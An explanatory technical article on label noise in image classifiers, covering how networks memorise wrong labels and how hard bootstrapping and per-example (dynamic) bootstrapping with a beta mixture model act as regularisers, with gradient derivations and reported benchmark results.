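# Hard bootstrapping losses and mixup as regularisers against label noise

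## Wrong labels and how neural networks come to memorise them

Label noise means wrong labels in a model's training data. Careful labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so many large datasets take their labels from crowd workers, search queries or the text around an image, which introduces errors. A standard example is Clothing1M, a collection of a million photographs from shopping websites. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) cites an estimate that 38.5% of its labels are wrong. A large neural network can fit these wrong labels as well as the correct ones, which lowers its accuracy on new examples.

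Hard bootstrapping and mixup can reduce the damage from wrong labels with small changes to ordinary training and little extra computation. Both are regularisers, which limit how closely a network fits its training data. Hard bootstrapping replaces part of each label with the class that the network currently ranks highest. Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of pairs of inputs and of their labels. How ordinary training handles a wrong label explains why these methods work and why they sometimes fail.

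### What a wrong label does to the gradient

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. The network computes a score for every class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which a picture scores 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

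The label takes the form of a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, so that chicken is (0, 1, 0). Cross-entropy measures how far the probabilities p are from the label y:

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

Only one entry of y is nonzero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. For the picture above, it is 0.37 if the label is chicken and 2.30 if the label is dog. Standard training minimises the average of this loss over the labels as given.

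Training lowers the loss by following its gradient. Write oₖ for the score of class k and c for the labelled class. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives L = log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ) − o_c. The derivative of the first term with respect to oₖ is pₖ, and the second term contributes −1 when k is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. Hence

∂L/∂oₖ = pₖ − yₖ

The gradient on the scores is the prediction minus the label. With the correct label, chicken, it is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so a gradient descent step raises the chicken score and lowers the other two. If an annotator mislabels the same picture as a dog, the gradient becomes (0.21, 0.69, −0.90), and the step raises the dog score and lowers the chicken score the most.

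The gradient with respect to the network's weights is this vector multiplied by the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. Those derivatives do not depend on the label, so label noise enters the gradient only through the difference p − y, as Liu and colleagues stress. As the network learns the true class of a clean (correctly labelled) example, p approaches y and the example stops contributing to the gradient. If the example is mislabelled, learning its true class moves p further from y, which strengthens the push towards the wrong answer.

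### Kinds of noise, and two ways to count it

In symmetric noise, the simplest model of label noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong and all wrong classes are equally likely. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, present it alongside the more general class-conditional noise, in which the chance of each error depends on the true class. A transition matrix, with one row per true class, describes class-conditional noise completely. Experiments with this kind of noise usually use asymmetric noise, which moves labels between classes that look alike.

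Real errors also depend on the individual input. A sharp photograph of a dog rarely gets the label "cat", but in one example from Islam and colleagues, lowering the contrast hides the fur and snout, leaving a silhouette that passes for a black cat. Speckle on a handwritten 4 can close its open top and make it look like a 9. This noise is called input-dependent (or instance-dependent), and no single transition matrix captures it.

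Open-set noise differs from these cases because the true class is not one of the dataset's classes, as when a photograph of a horse appears in a dataset whose only classes are cat, chicken and dog. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), which compares ways to correct noisy labels, counts it among the four common types of noise in the literature. Open-set noise is a problem for any method that tries to repair labels, because every class the method could choose is wrong.

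Researchers measure symmetric noise in two ways. Some select a share of the examples and give each a class drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. Others draw only from the wrong classes. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) describe both in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. If the selected share is ρ and there are N classes, the first convention leaves ρ(N − 1)/N of the labels wrong, and the second leaves ρ wrong. With ten classes and a noise level of 80%, the first makes 72% of the labels wrong and the second 80%. With two classes, the first makes only half of the selected labels wrong. The conventions are easy to confuse. For example, the definition in *Forget or Fine-tune?* describes the first in words but gives the formula for the second.

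The eight-point difference changes the problem at high noise levels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. At 80% noise, the first convention labels 28% of cat pictures "cat" and 8% with each of the nine other classes. The second labels 20% "cat" and about 9% with each other class. A network that learned only the average pattern for each class would still rank the true class first under both conventions, though by a thinner margin under the second. At 90%, the second convention makes all ten labels equally frequent, so they carry no information about the true class, whereas under the first the true label is still the most common.

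Above 90% noise, the second convention makes the true label the rarest. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every training image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a wrong label, accuracy on new images was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had in effect learned to avoid the correct digit. The threshold is much lower for asymmetric noise. If more than half of the cats are labelled "dog", the most common label for a cat is wrong.

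### Early learning, then memorisation

Up to those limits, the average pattern still favours the true class, and networks learn that pattern first. In this first phase of training, called early learning, the network predicts the true class even for many mislabelled examples. It later fits the wrong labels of individual examples, which is called memorisation.

Liu and colleagues showed both phases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the training labels at random. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, and tracked the clean and mislabelled examples separately. The network first assigned many of the mislabelled photographs to their true classes. As training went on, its predictions for those photographs switched to the wrong labels.

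Baygorrea and Gomes measured this sequence in a much smaller network trained on MNIST, with 40% of the labels wrong by the second convention. After five passes through the data, the network predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images and their assigned wrong label for at most 3%. It had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by about pass 12, half by pass 20 and 98% by pass 200. Accuracy on new images peaked at 96.5% around the fifth pass and fell to 65.9% by the end of training.

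Liu and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier, so they are not peculiar to deep networks. Their data consist of n points in p dimensions, in two round clusters centred at v and −v, for a unit vector v. The spread σ of the clusters in any one direction is small, but there are so many dimensions that each point lies much further from its own centre than the two centres lie from each other. Each point therefore has a small component along v, which reveals its class, and a large random component specific to that point. With probability Δ, a coin flip replaces the label, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels is wrong.

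Their Theorem 1 assumes that σ is below a threshold that depends on Δ, that p/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1, and that n and p both grow towards infinity. Under those assumptions, gradient descent on the cross-entropy goes through both phases with probability approaching 1.

At the start, the classifier gives every point a probability near one half, so the differences p − y all have about the same size. The gradient is therefore close to an average of the points, each with the sign of its label. The random components largely cancel in that average, but along v the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by (1 − Δ/2) − Δ/2 = 1 − Δ, so descent moves the classifier towards v. If the spread is small enough, accuracy on the mislabelled points rises in this phase from about one half to more than 99.99%.

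As the classifier improves along v, the gradient in that direction shrinks. Suppose Δ = 0.4, so that 20% of the labels are wrong. Ignoring the spread of the clusters, once the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true class, the difference between prediction and label is 0.2 for each clean point and 0.8 for each mislabelled one. Clean points are four times as numerous, so the two groups' gradients along v cancel exactly (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), and the classifier stops improving in that direction. The remaining gradient lies in directions specific to single points, where each mislabelled point contributes four times as much as a clean one.

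The classifier can fit every wrong label if p/n, the ratio of dimensions to data points, is high enough. With 20% of labels wrong, a ratio above 0.8 is enough for some hyperplane to separate the points exactly according to their given labels. Gradient descent on this loss finds such a hyperplane if it runs long enough. The condition also limits p/n to below 1, because the result would be trivial if there were at least as many dimensions as points, when a linear classifier can fit any labelling.

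The theorem covers a linear model with two classes and gives no time by which memorisation is complete. The case for extending it to deep networks rests on the shared form of the gradient and on experiments like the one on CIFAR-10. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap between the linear model and deep networks by analysing a nonlinear two-layer convolutional network. Each input has one patch that carries the class signal and one patch of random noise, and the labels flip with a fixed probability below one half.

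They split the network's weights into a part aligned with the signal and parts aligned with the noise patches of individual examples, and tracked both during training. In the first stage the signal part stays ahead, and at the end of this stage the network classifies every clean example correctly and assigns every mislabelled example to its true class. In the second stage the training loss goes to zero, and the noise part overtakes the signal part for a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples.

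Two of their results matter in practice. If training stops at the end of the first stage, the error on new data is exponentially small. The loss also separates the two groups perfectly then, with every clean example at or below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss of a fifty-fifty guess between two classes) and every mislabelled example at or above it. On real data, no one can compute when the first stage ends, so Han and colleagues recommend watching accuracy on held-out examples.

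They also prove that continued training leaves an error of at least half the smaller flipping probability, but this result depends on the special assumption that test inputs reuse noise patches from the training set. A memorised patch can therefore reappear at test time and lead the network to predict the wrong label it was trained with. The analysis covers only random label flips, not input-dependent errors.

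### Exceptions to the pattern

The order of the two phases depends on how the network is trained. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), computing every update from the whole training set. At the very start, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones. The same happened on MNIST with 20% of labels wrong. After one pass, the network matched 10.75% of the wrong labels and 2.89% of the right ones. By the second pass, it matched 5.71% of the wrong labels and 48.09% of the right ones.

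The MNIST result is weak evidence of early memorisation, since random guessing among ten digits would match about 10% of any set of labels. The figure for clean images is more surprising. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or vanish when each update uses a small batch of examples, as is usual in practice.

More importantly, Liu and Lu found that even with 80% of the labels wrong, the arithmetic networks had learned the correct rule internally, but reproducing the wrong labels masked it in the output. By keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights, they recovered nearly perfect accuracy on new sums. Networks well beyond the size needed to fit every wrong label also did better on new sums as they grew. Memorisation therefore does not necessarily erase what a network learned early in training. However, the filter relies on the periodic structure of modular arithmetic, which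 photographs lack.

Wrong labels also do harm because they persist. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a training method that deliberately flips labels at random during the updates. In that analysis, the flips keep the memorised part of the weights oscillating within a fixed range while the learned signal continues to grow. A mislabelled photograph in a dataset, by contrast, carries the same wrong label on every pass.

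### Best and last accuracy

Accuracy on new data first rises and then falls during training, so researchers report both the best accuracy, which is the highest the network reaches on test data at any point, and the last accuracy, measured when training ends. A gap between them indicates memorisation. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) reports both for standard training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an image network. It uses the first convention for symmetric noise, in which the random draw can return the true class.

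| Noise level | Labels actually wrong | Best accuracy | Last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| 20% | 18% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| 50% | 45% | 79.8% | 58.4% |
| 80% | 72% | 63.3% | 26.3% |

At the 80% noise level, the network loses 37 points of accuracy between its peak and the end of training. The size of the drop depends on the training schedule. With a different schedule, Arazo and colleagues got a peak of 67.8% and a final accuracy of 25.3%.

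Best accuracy overstates how well every method would perform in practice, because finding the peak requires test data with correct labels, and someone with only noisy data cannot be sure where the peak is. Liu and colleagues warn that published comparisons mix results from papers that report peak test accuracy with results from papers that use a separate validation set to choose when to stop training.

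Label noise can also lower accuracy without creating a gap between the best and last accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, standard training with 20% label noise had a best and last accuracy of 62.0%, about 14 points below the 76.1% the same network reached when trained on clean labels.

### Where a regulariser can act

Stopping training at the peak is the simplest defence, but the network then misses whatever it could still have learned from the clean examples. The alternative is to keep training but change what drives memorisation. Each example affects the gradient through its input, which determines the prediction p and its sensitivity to the weights, and through its target, the vector y in p − y.

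One option is to leave the input alone and change the target. Early learning supplies a candidate for the replacement, since in that phase the network's own prediction is right for most mislabelled examples. If the target moves towards that prediction, the push towards the wrong label shrinks. Hard bootstrapping does this directly. (Liu and colleagues reach a similar effect by adding a term to the loss that favours agreement with the network's earlier predictions.)

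The other option is to change the input and the target together, as mixup does. A network memorises a wrong label by linking it to the peculiarities of one input, which relies on seeing the two together repeatedly. Mixup blends each example with a different partner on every pass, so the network rarely trains on the original input with its original label.

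## Hard bootstrapping: training on a blend of the given label and the model's prediction

Whether hard bootstrapping stops memorisation depends mainly on the prediction weight w, the share of the training target taken from the network's prediction instead of the given label. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method with a small weight, and later tests on photographs found that it made almost no difference.

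### Origins in self-training

Training a model on its own output predates deep learning. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used it to identify the senses of ambiguous words in text. One was "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. Out of 7,538 uses, Yarowsky labelled only those that appeared with a word that indicated the sense: 82 with "life" and 106 with "manufacturing".

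A simple classifier trained on these seeds learned further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment". It then labelled the remaining uses, and Yarowsky added those it labelled most confidently to the training set. He repeated these steps until the set stopped changing, and reached an accuracy above 96% with no hand-labelled training data. The procedure could recover from a few misleading seeds if most of the seeds fitted a consistent pattern, because better clues outranked the misleading ones in later rounds.

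Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the idea to neural networks trained on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Lee labelled each unlabelled image with the class the network predicted as most probable, and recomputed this label at every update of the network. With 600 labelled MNIST digits, this cut the error on new digits from 8.57% to 5.03%. Early predictions are poor, so Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight in the loss for the first 100 passes through the data, then raised their weight steadily until pass 600.

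Reed and colleagues extended the method to images that all have labels, some of them wrong. They took the name "bootstrapping" partly from Yarowsky's work.

### The hard and soft losses

As before, y is the given label and p the predicted probabilities. Let z be the one-hot vector of the most likely class. The hard bootstrapping loss is

L_hard = −Σₖ [(1 − w) yₖ + w zₖ] log pₖ

Soft bootstrapping uses the full probabilities in place of z:

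L_soft = −Σₖ [(1 − w) yₖ + w pₖ] log pₖ

With w = 0, both losses are the ordinary cross-entropy. (Reed and colleagues write β for the weight on the given label, so their β is 1 − w.) If we multiply the network's scores by a factor T before the softmax, the output is p when T is 1 and approaches z as T grows, so the two losses are the ends of one family. Reed and colleagues tested only the two ends.

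In the previous section's example, an annotator labelled a picture of a chicken "dog", and the network gave it probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. With w = 0.2, the hard target is 0.2 chicken and 0.8 dog. The soft target is 0.04 cat, 0.14 chicken and 0.82 dog.

Reed and colleagues describe training on the hard loss as alternating between two steps, much like expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden, in this case the true label. For each small batch of examples, the first step estimates the true label by combining the given label with the current prediction, and the second fits the network to that estimate with a gradient step. A better network therefore produces better estimates, which in turn improve the network. The resemblance is loose because expectation-maximisation would work out how likely each class is from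 a model of how the errors arise, whereas here the researcher chooses w by hand.

### What each loss does to the gradient

In the second step, the target stays fixed while the network moves. The derivation in the previous section works for any target t whose entries sum to 1, so the gradient on the scores is p − t. For soft bootstrapping this gives

pₖ − (1 − w) yₖ − w pₖ = (1 − w)(pₖ − yₖ)

This is the gradient of standard training multiplied by 1 − w. The factor is the same for every example, clean or mislabelled, so mislabelled examples have the same relative influence as in standard training. The effect is like slightly lowering the learning rate, which does not correct for label noise.

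The result is different if the gradient also flows through the target, as it does in most software unless the programmer blocks it. The p inside the target then counts as a function of the weights, and the loss splits into two parts:

L_soft = (1 − w) × (cross-entropy with the given label) + w H(p), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

H is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Minimising it makes the network more confident in whatever it already predicts. Before multiplying by w, the gradient of this extra term with respect to the score of class k is −pₖ(log pₖ + H), so a descent step raises the scores of the likelier classes and lowers the others. Reed and colleagues point out that soft bootstrapping is equivalent to this entropy penalty. Lee makes the same connection for pseudo-labels and reports that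 average entropy on unlabelled digits was 0.035 without them and 0.007 with them.

Hard bootstrapping avoids the ambiguity, because a very small change in the weights does not change which class is on top. Its gradient is

pₖ − (1 − w) yₖ − w zₖ

If the prediction agrees with the label, z equals y and the gradient is the same as in standard training. If they disagree, the gradient is lower by w on the predicted class and higher by w on the labelled class, which changes its direction. For the mislabelled chicken, standard training gives a gradient of (0.21, 0.69, −0.90) for cat, chicken and dog. Soft bootstrapping with a fixed target and w = 0.8 gives (0.04, 0.14, −0.18), which has the same direction and a fifth of the length. Hard bootstrapping with w = 0.8 gives (0.21, −0.11, −0.10), so a descent step raises the chicken score as well as the dog score.

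Suppose the network has since become more confident, with 0.9 on chicken and 0.1 on dog. The pull towards the wrong label is the amount by which the gradient raises the dog score:

| Prediction weight w | Hard bootstrapping | Soft bootstrapping, target fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

At w = 0.2 most of the pull towards the wrong label remains, and the hard and soft versions differ little at first but more as training goes on. The soft pull, (1 − w)(1 − p_dog), stays positive until the network is certain of the wrong label. The hard pull, (1 − w) − p_dog, reaches zero when p_dog equals 1 − w, provided that chicken is still the most likely class.

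### The one-half threshold

That condition holds only if w is more than one half. Suppose the network is large enough to fit each example separately, so that training moves its prediction on this picture to the point where that picture's loss is lowest. While chicken has the highest probability, that point is p_dog = 1 − w and p_chicken = w.

With w = 0.2, p_dog rises towards 0.8. Once it passes 0.5, dog is the most likely class and z switches to dog. The target is then the wrong label alone, so training on this example is identical to standard training and the network memorises the label completely. Bootstrapping only delays the memorisation. If the scores followed the gradient freely, p_dog would take about 1.4 times as long to climb from 0.1 to 0.5 as in standard training.

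With a weight of w = 0.8 on the model's prediction, p_dog stops at 0.2, where the loss is 0.50, and chicken remains the predicted class. Memorising the label would bring the loss down to zero, but the loss would first have to rise to 0.69 at p_dog = 0.5, and gradient descent on this example alone does not take it there. When w is below one half, the loss falls steadily all the way to memorisation.

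Soft bootstrapping with the gradient flowing through the target also has a ridge, but with two classes it appears only when w is above about 0.78. The entropy penalty is weak when two classes have nearly equal probability, which is where it would need to counteract the wrong label.

Early in training, though, networks mostly fit patterns that many examples share rather than each example separately, and a small w does have some effect at that stage. In the two-cluster example from the previous section, with 20% of labels wrong, the pulls of the clean and mislabelled examples balanced once the classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.8.

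Hard bootstrapping reduces each mislabelled example's pull by a fraction w, as long as the classifier predicts that example's true class. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the balance moves to 1 − η(1 − w), so the network learns the shared pattern as though only η(1 − w) of the labels were wrong. With η = 0.2, the balance is 0.84 for w = 0.2 and 0.96 for w = 0.8. The mislabelled examples still pull the network towards their given labels, however, and when w is below one half, a network with enough capacity memorises those labels if training lasts long enough.

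### Confirmation bias

A large w also has a drawback, because the loss treats a wrong label and a wrong prediction in the same way. Suppose the network classifies a correctly labelled dog as a chicken, with the same probabilities as before, 0.1 for dog and 0.9 for chicken. With w = 0.8, the pull towards the correct class is only 0.1, and it stops when p_dog reaches 0.2. The network keeps a mistake that standard training would have corrected.

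Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as this kind of feedback, in which training on incorrect predictions raises the model's confidence in them and makes it tend to resist new changes. They study unlabelled images, which have no label to correct a mistake. With w above one half, a clean example still has its label, but the label is too weak to change the prediction. Reed and colleagues similarly warned that too much distrust of the labels could end in "a delusional agent".

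Whether the blend improves the targets overall depends on how often the labels and the predictions are wrong. Let e be the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. The share of the total target weight that falls on wrong classes is

(1 − w) η + w e

This is lower than η only if e is lower than η, meaning the network's predictions on the training set are more accurate than the labels. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the network misclassifies 5% of the training examples, 33% of the target weight is still on wrong classes with w = 0.2, and 12% with w = 0.8. On a ten-class task, an untrained network misclassifies about 90% of the examples, so w = 0.8 would raise the figure to 80%. It therefore makes sense to start with a low w or a partly trained network. This also suggests giving each example its own w, high where the label is probably wrong and low elsewhere.

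*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model's predictions can be better training labels than the noisy labels it was given. The model trains on the noisy labels, predicts a class for every training example, and then trains again on those predictions alone. This is like setting w = 1 with the predictions frozen. The proof is for a linear classifier and two classes that a flat boundary separates with a margin, where each label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half.

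The wrong labels in this setting are spread evenly over the data, but the first classifier is most likely to be wrong about points close to the boundary, and it corrects many of the mislabelled points further away. Das and colleagues show that the second round of training improves accuracy on new data when η is close enough to one half and the number of training examples is between d/(1 − 2η)² and d²/(1 − 2η)², where d is the number of input dimensions and the bounds ignore constants and a logarithmic factor. The benefit grows with the noise level and with the distance between the classes. In their illustration, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart and did nothing when they were close together.

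The proof does not cover predictions that change during training, as they do in hard bootstrapping. In their neural network experiments, Das and colleagues recommend retraining only on the examples whose predicted class matches the given label. This improved the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by 6.4% when they had randomised the labels to protect privacy. The method discards the examples where label and prediction disagree, and these are the only examples that hard bootstrapping treats differently from standard training.

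### Tests on digits and faces

Reed and colleagues first tested their losses on MNIST. They added class-conditional noise by choosing a fixed permutation of the ten digits and applying it to each training label with a set probability, so every mislabelled 4, for instance, got the same wrong label. The network was small, with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units.

They first trained a network on the noisy labels in the standard way, then continued training it with the new loss. The best prediction weights were 0.2 for hard bootstrapping and 0.05 for soft. Training from scratch was also possible, but starting from the trained network let them use a smaller w and reach a good result sooner.

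Hard bootstrapping was far more accurate than standard training on the corrupted labels. It did nearly as well as a more elaborate method from the same paper that learns which digits the noise confuses. Soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than standard training overall, though it helped somewhat at high noise levels. This is expected, since its loss either shrinks the whole gradient by 5% or adds a weak entropy penalty.

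The one-half threshold applies to a network that fits each example separately, so it does not rule out the success of w = 0.2. A permutation gives all of a digit's wrong labels to one other class, so much of the damage is to the pattern the network learns across that digit's examples. At 40% noise, a network that learns only the average pattern gives the true digit a probability of 0.6 and the other class 0.4, and quirks of a particular image can easily reverse that order. Hard bootstrapping with w = 0.2 changes these probabilities to 0.68 and 0.32. This is a likely reason for the gain, although Reed and colleagues did not test it. If more than half of the labels were permuted, the average prediction would be wrong, and bootstrapping would reinforce the error.

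Reed et al. next tested emotion recognition on the Toronto Faces Database, where 4,178 images have one of seven emotion labels. They added no noise to these labels, but people often disagree about which emotion a face shows. Hard bootstrapping reached 86.8% accuracy, against 85.3% for standard training and 85.6% for soft bootstrapping. The best earlier result they list is 85.4%. The gain is modest, and because the noise level is unknown, it is hard to say how much of it came from resisting wrong labels.

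### Later tests on CIFAR-10

The results did not carry over to random noise on photographs. In 2019, Arazo and colleagues tested both losses on CIFAR-10 with Reed and colleagues' prediction weights, 0.2 for hard bootstrapping and 0.05 for soft. This is static bootstrapping, which uses one fixed w for every example. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 120 passes, using the standard loss for the first 30. The noise was symmetric, counted as in the previous section's table. Each cell gives the best accuracy and then the last.

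| Noise level | Standard training | Static soft | Static hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.8% / 93.7% | 93.9% / 93.9% | 93.8% / 93.8% |
| 20% | 89.7% / 81.8% | 89.7% / 81.7% | 89.7% / 81.4% |
| 50% | 84.8% / 55.9% | 84.8% / 55.9% | 84.8% / 56.4% |
| 80% | 67.8% / 25.3% | 67.8% / 24.8% | 68.0% / 25.7% |

At 50% noise, hard bootstrapping ended half a point above standard training, and both had lost more than 28 points since their peak. Waiting for 30 passes gave the network time to learn the general pattern first, so a poor starting point is unlikely to explain the failure. The results are consistent with the threshold for a network that can fit every label. With w = 0.2, the correct predictions flip to the wrong labels one at a time, and once a prediction has flipped, the loss no longer counteracts the wrong label. Arazo and colleagues similarly conclude that a small fixed weight limits how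 far the loss can correct a wrong label.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise and found bootstrapping within one point of standard training at noise levels from 20% to 80%. On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, bootstrapping reached 62.1% against 59.2% for standard training at 20% noise, and 45.1% against 42.7% at 40% noise. These gains fit the explanation for the permuted digits, but the evidence is weak because Liu and colleagues ran bootstrapping themselves and copied the figures for standard training from another paper.

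In the other comparison, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise*, found bootstrapping slightly worse than standard training on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 85.2% against 86.9% at 20% symmetric noise, and 79.2% against 81.3% at 50%. They also found that the best fixed w changes with the noise level, and that values as close as 0.2 and 0.4 can give quite different results. This makes a fixed w hard to choose, because someone with only noisy data usually doesn't know the noise level.

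### Missing boxes

The largest gain that Reed and colleagues reported was in detecting people in photographs, where the usual error is a missing label. Annotators draw a box around each object, but in a crowded scene they often leave some out. The detector in this test, MultiBox, has a fixed set of candidate locations and gives each a confidence c between 0 and 1 that it contains an object. The target t is 1 if an annotator drew a matching box and 0 otherwise. Every location therefore has its own two-class problem, with the loss

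−t log c − (1 − t) log(1 − c)

Where a person has no box, the target is 0 and the gradient on the score is the detector's confidence c, so the loss pushes the score down harder when the detector is more confident. Hard bootstrapping raises the target to w wherever there is no box and c is above one half, which reduces the gradient to c − w. Where there is a box but c is below one half, it lowers the target from 1 to 1 − w, which slightly weakens the correction when the detector misses a labelled person.

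Reed and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises how many people the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct:

| Training | Average precision | Share of people found at 60% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.9% | 14.3% |
| Ignoring the four most confident locations | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 43.6% | 42.8% |
| Hard bootstrapping | 44.6% | 43.9% |

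The second row shows an older method that drops the four locations with the highest confidence from the loss. It does almost as well as hard bootstrapping, even though it doesn't use predictions as targets. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from weakening the penalty on confident detections, and any method that does this may get a similar result.

The strong result for soft bootstrapping is harder to explain, since soft bootstrapping with a fixed target only shrinks the gradient. Perhaps the gradient also flowed through the target, which would have added the entropy penalty. Or shrinking the confidence loss may have changed its balance with the part of MultiBox's loss that adjusts box positions.

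A missing box always labels a person as background, so the errors add up and lower the detector's confidence in people generally. If 40% of the people had no box and the detector could not tell them from the rest, its confidence in a person would settle at 0.6. Random wrong classes are spread across the other classes, so the average pattern survives and the main damage comes later, from memorisation.

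To fit the labels exactly, the detector would have to find some difference between the people with boxes and those without. Reed and colleagues observe that this is the opposite of what a detector should learn, which is to treat objects of the same category alike. Missing boxes therefore do much of their harm to the shared pattern, where even a small w has an effect. The detector had also trained beforehand on locating objects of any kind, so its confident predictions were already informative when bootstrapping began.

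Their last experiment, on detecting objects from 200 categories, supports the same conclusion. In this system, MultiBox proposes the boxes and a separate network classifies their contents. With standard training for both, the average precision across categories was 39.8%. Hard bootstrapping in the classifier alone raised it to 40.0%, and in MultiBox alone to 40.3%. Using it in both gave 40.3% again, so most of the small gain came from MultiBox, which has to handle missing boxes.

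## Setting the blend separately for each example

Hard bootstrapping keeps a large network from memorising a wrong label only if the prediction weight w is above one half. On a clean example, the only effect of such a weight is to keep the network from correcting its mistakes. Using the same w for every example is therefore a compromise between noisy and clean examples.

In the previous section's example, 40% of the labels were wrong, the network misclassified 5% of the training examples, and even w = 0.8 left 12% of the target weight on wrong classes. If w were 0 for every clean example and 1 for every mislabelled one, the only wrong targets would be those of mislabelled examples that the network also misclassifies. That is 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of examples if the network misclassifies both groups equally often. In practice, the wrong labels are not known in advance, so Arazo and colleagues estimate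 which labels are wrong from each example's loss and set w accordingly. They call this dynamic bootstrapping.

### The loss as evidence of a wrong label

During early learning, the loss on the given label is small for most clean examples and large for most mislabelled ones. If the network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for chicken and 0.1 for dog, the loss is 0.11 when the label is chicken and 2.30 when it is dog.

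This difference is temporary. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Dynamic Loss Thresholding*, tracked the losses during standard training on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. The mislabelled examples had notably larger losses at first, but late in training the two groups looked alike, because the network had fitted both. (Yang and colleagues also use the change to estimate an unknown noise level: the examples whose loss falls furthest between the early and late stages are probably the mislabelled ones.)

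The losses are therefore informative only after the network has learned the general pattern and before it memorises individual labels. Bootstrapping can extend this period. If the estimated weights stop the network from fitting the wrong labels, the losses on those labels stay high, so the next estimate is also reliable.

### Fitting a mixture to the losses

Arazo and colleagues begin with 30 passes of standard training at a learning rate of 0.1, then cut the rate tenfold and switch to bootstrapping. After each pass they compute the ordinary cross-entropy of every example against its given label, though this is no longer the training loss. They divide these values by the largest, so that all lie between 0 and 1, and move any value within 0.0001 of 0 or 1 inwards to keep the calculation stable.

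Let ℓ be the rescaled loss. The method assumes that clean examples (group 0) and mislabelled examples (group 1) each have losses that follow a beta distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is

p(ℓ | a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / (Γ(a) Γ(b))] ℓ^(a − 1) (1 − ℓ)^(b − 1)

Here a and b are positive numbers that set the shape, and the gamma function Γ, an extension of the factorial, makes the total probability 1. With a small a and a large b, the density piles up next to zero, as the losses of clean examples do. When both exceed 1, it has a hump in the middle. If π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two groups, the density of all the losses together is

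p(ℓ) = π₀ p(ℓ | a₀, b₀) + π₁ p(ℓ | a₁, b₁)

Nobody knows which group an example belongs to, so the fit uses expectation-maximisation. The expectation step keeps the shapes and shares fixed and computes the probability that each example i belongs to group k:

γₖ(ℓᵢ) = πₖ p(ℓᵢ | aₖ, bₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(ℓᵢ | aⱼ, bⱼ)

The maximisation step keeps these probabilities fixed and updates the groups. For each group it computes a weighted mean and variance of the losses, along with the group's share of the N examples:

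mₖ = Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ) ℓᵢ / Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ)

sₖ² = Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ) (ℓᵢ − mₖ)² / Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ)

πₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ)

It then chooses the beta distribution with that mean and variance:

aₖ = mₖ [mₖ(1 − mₖ)/sₖ² − 1]

bₖ = aₖ (1 − mₖ)/mₖ

These formulas follow from the beta distribution's mean, m = a/(a + b), and its variance, m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Matching the mean and variance is a quick substitute for the textbook maximisation step, which would find the shapes that make the observed losses most probable but has no closed formula for a beta distribution.

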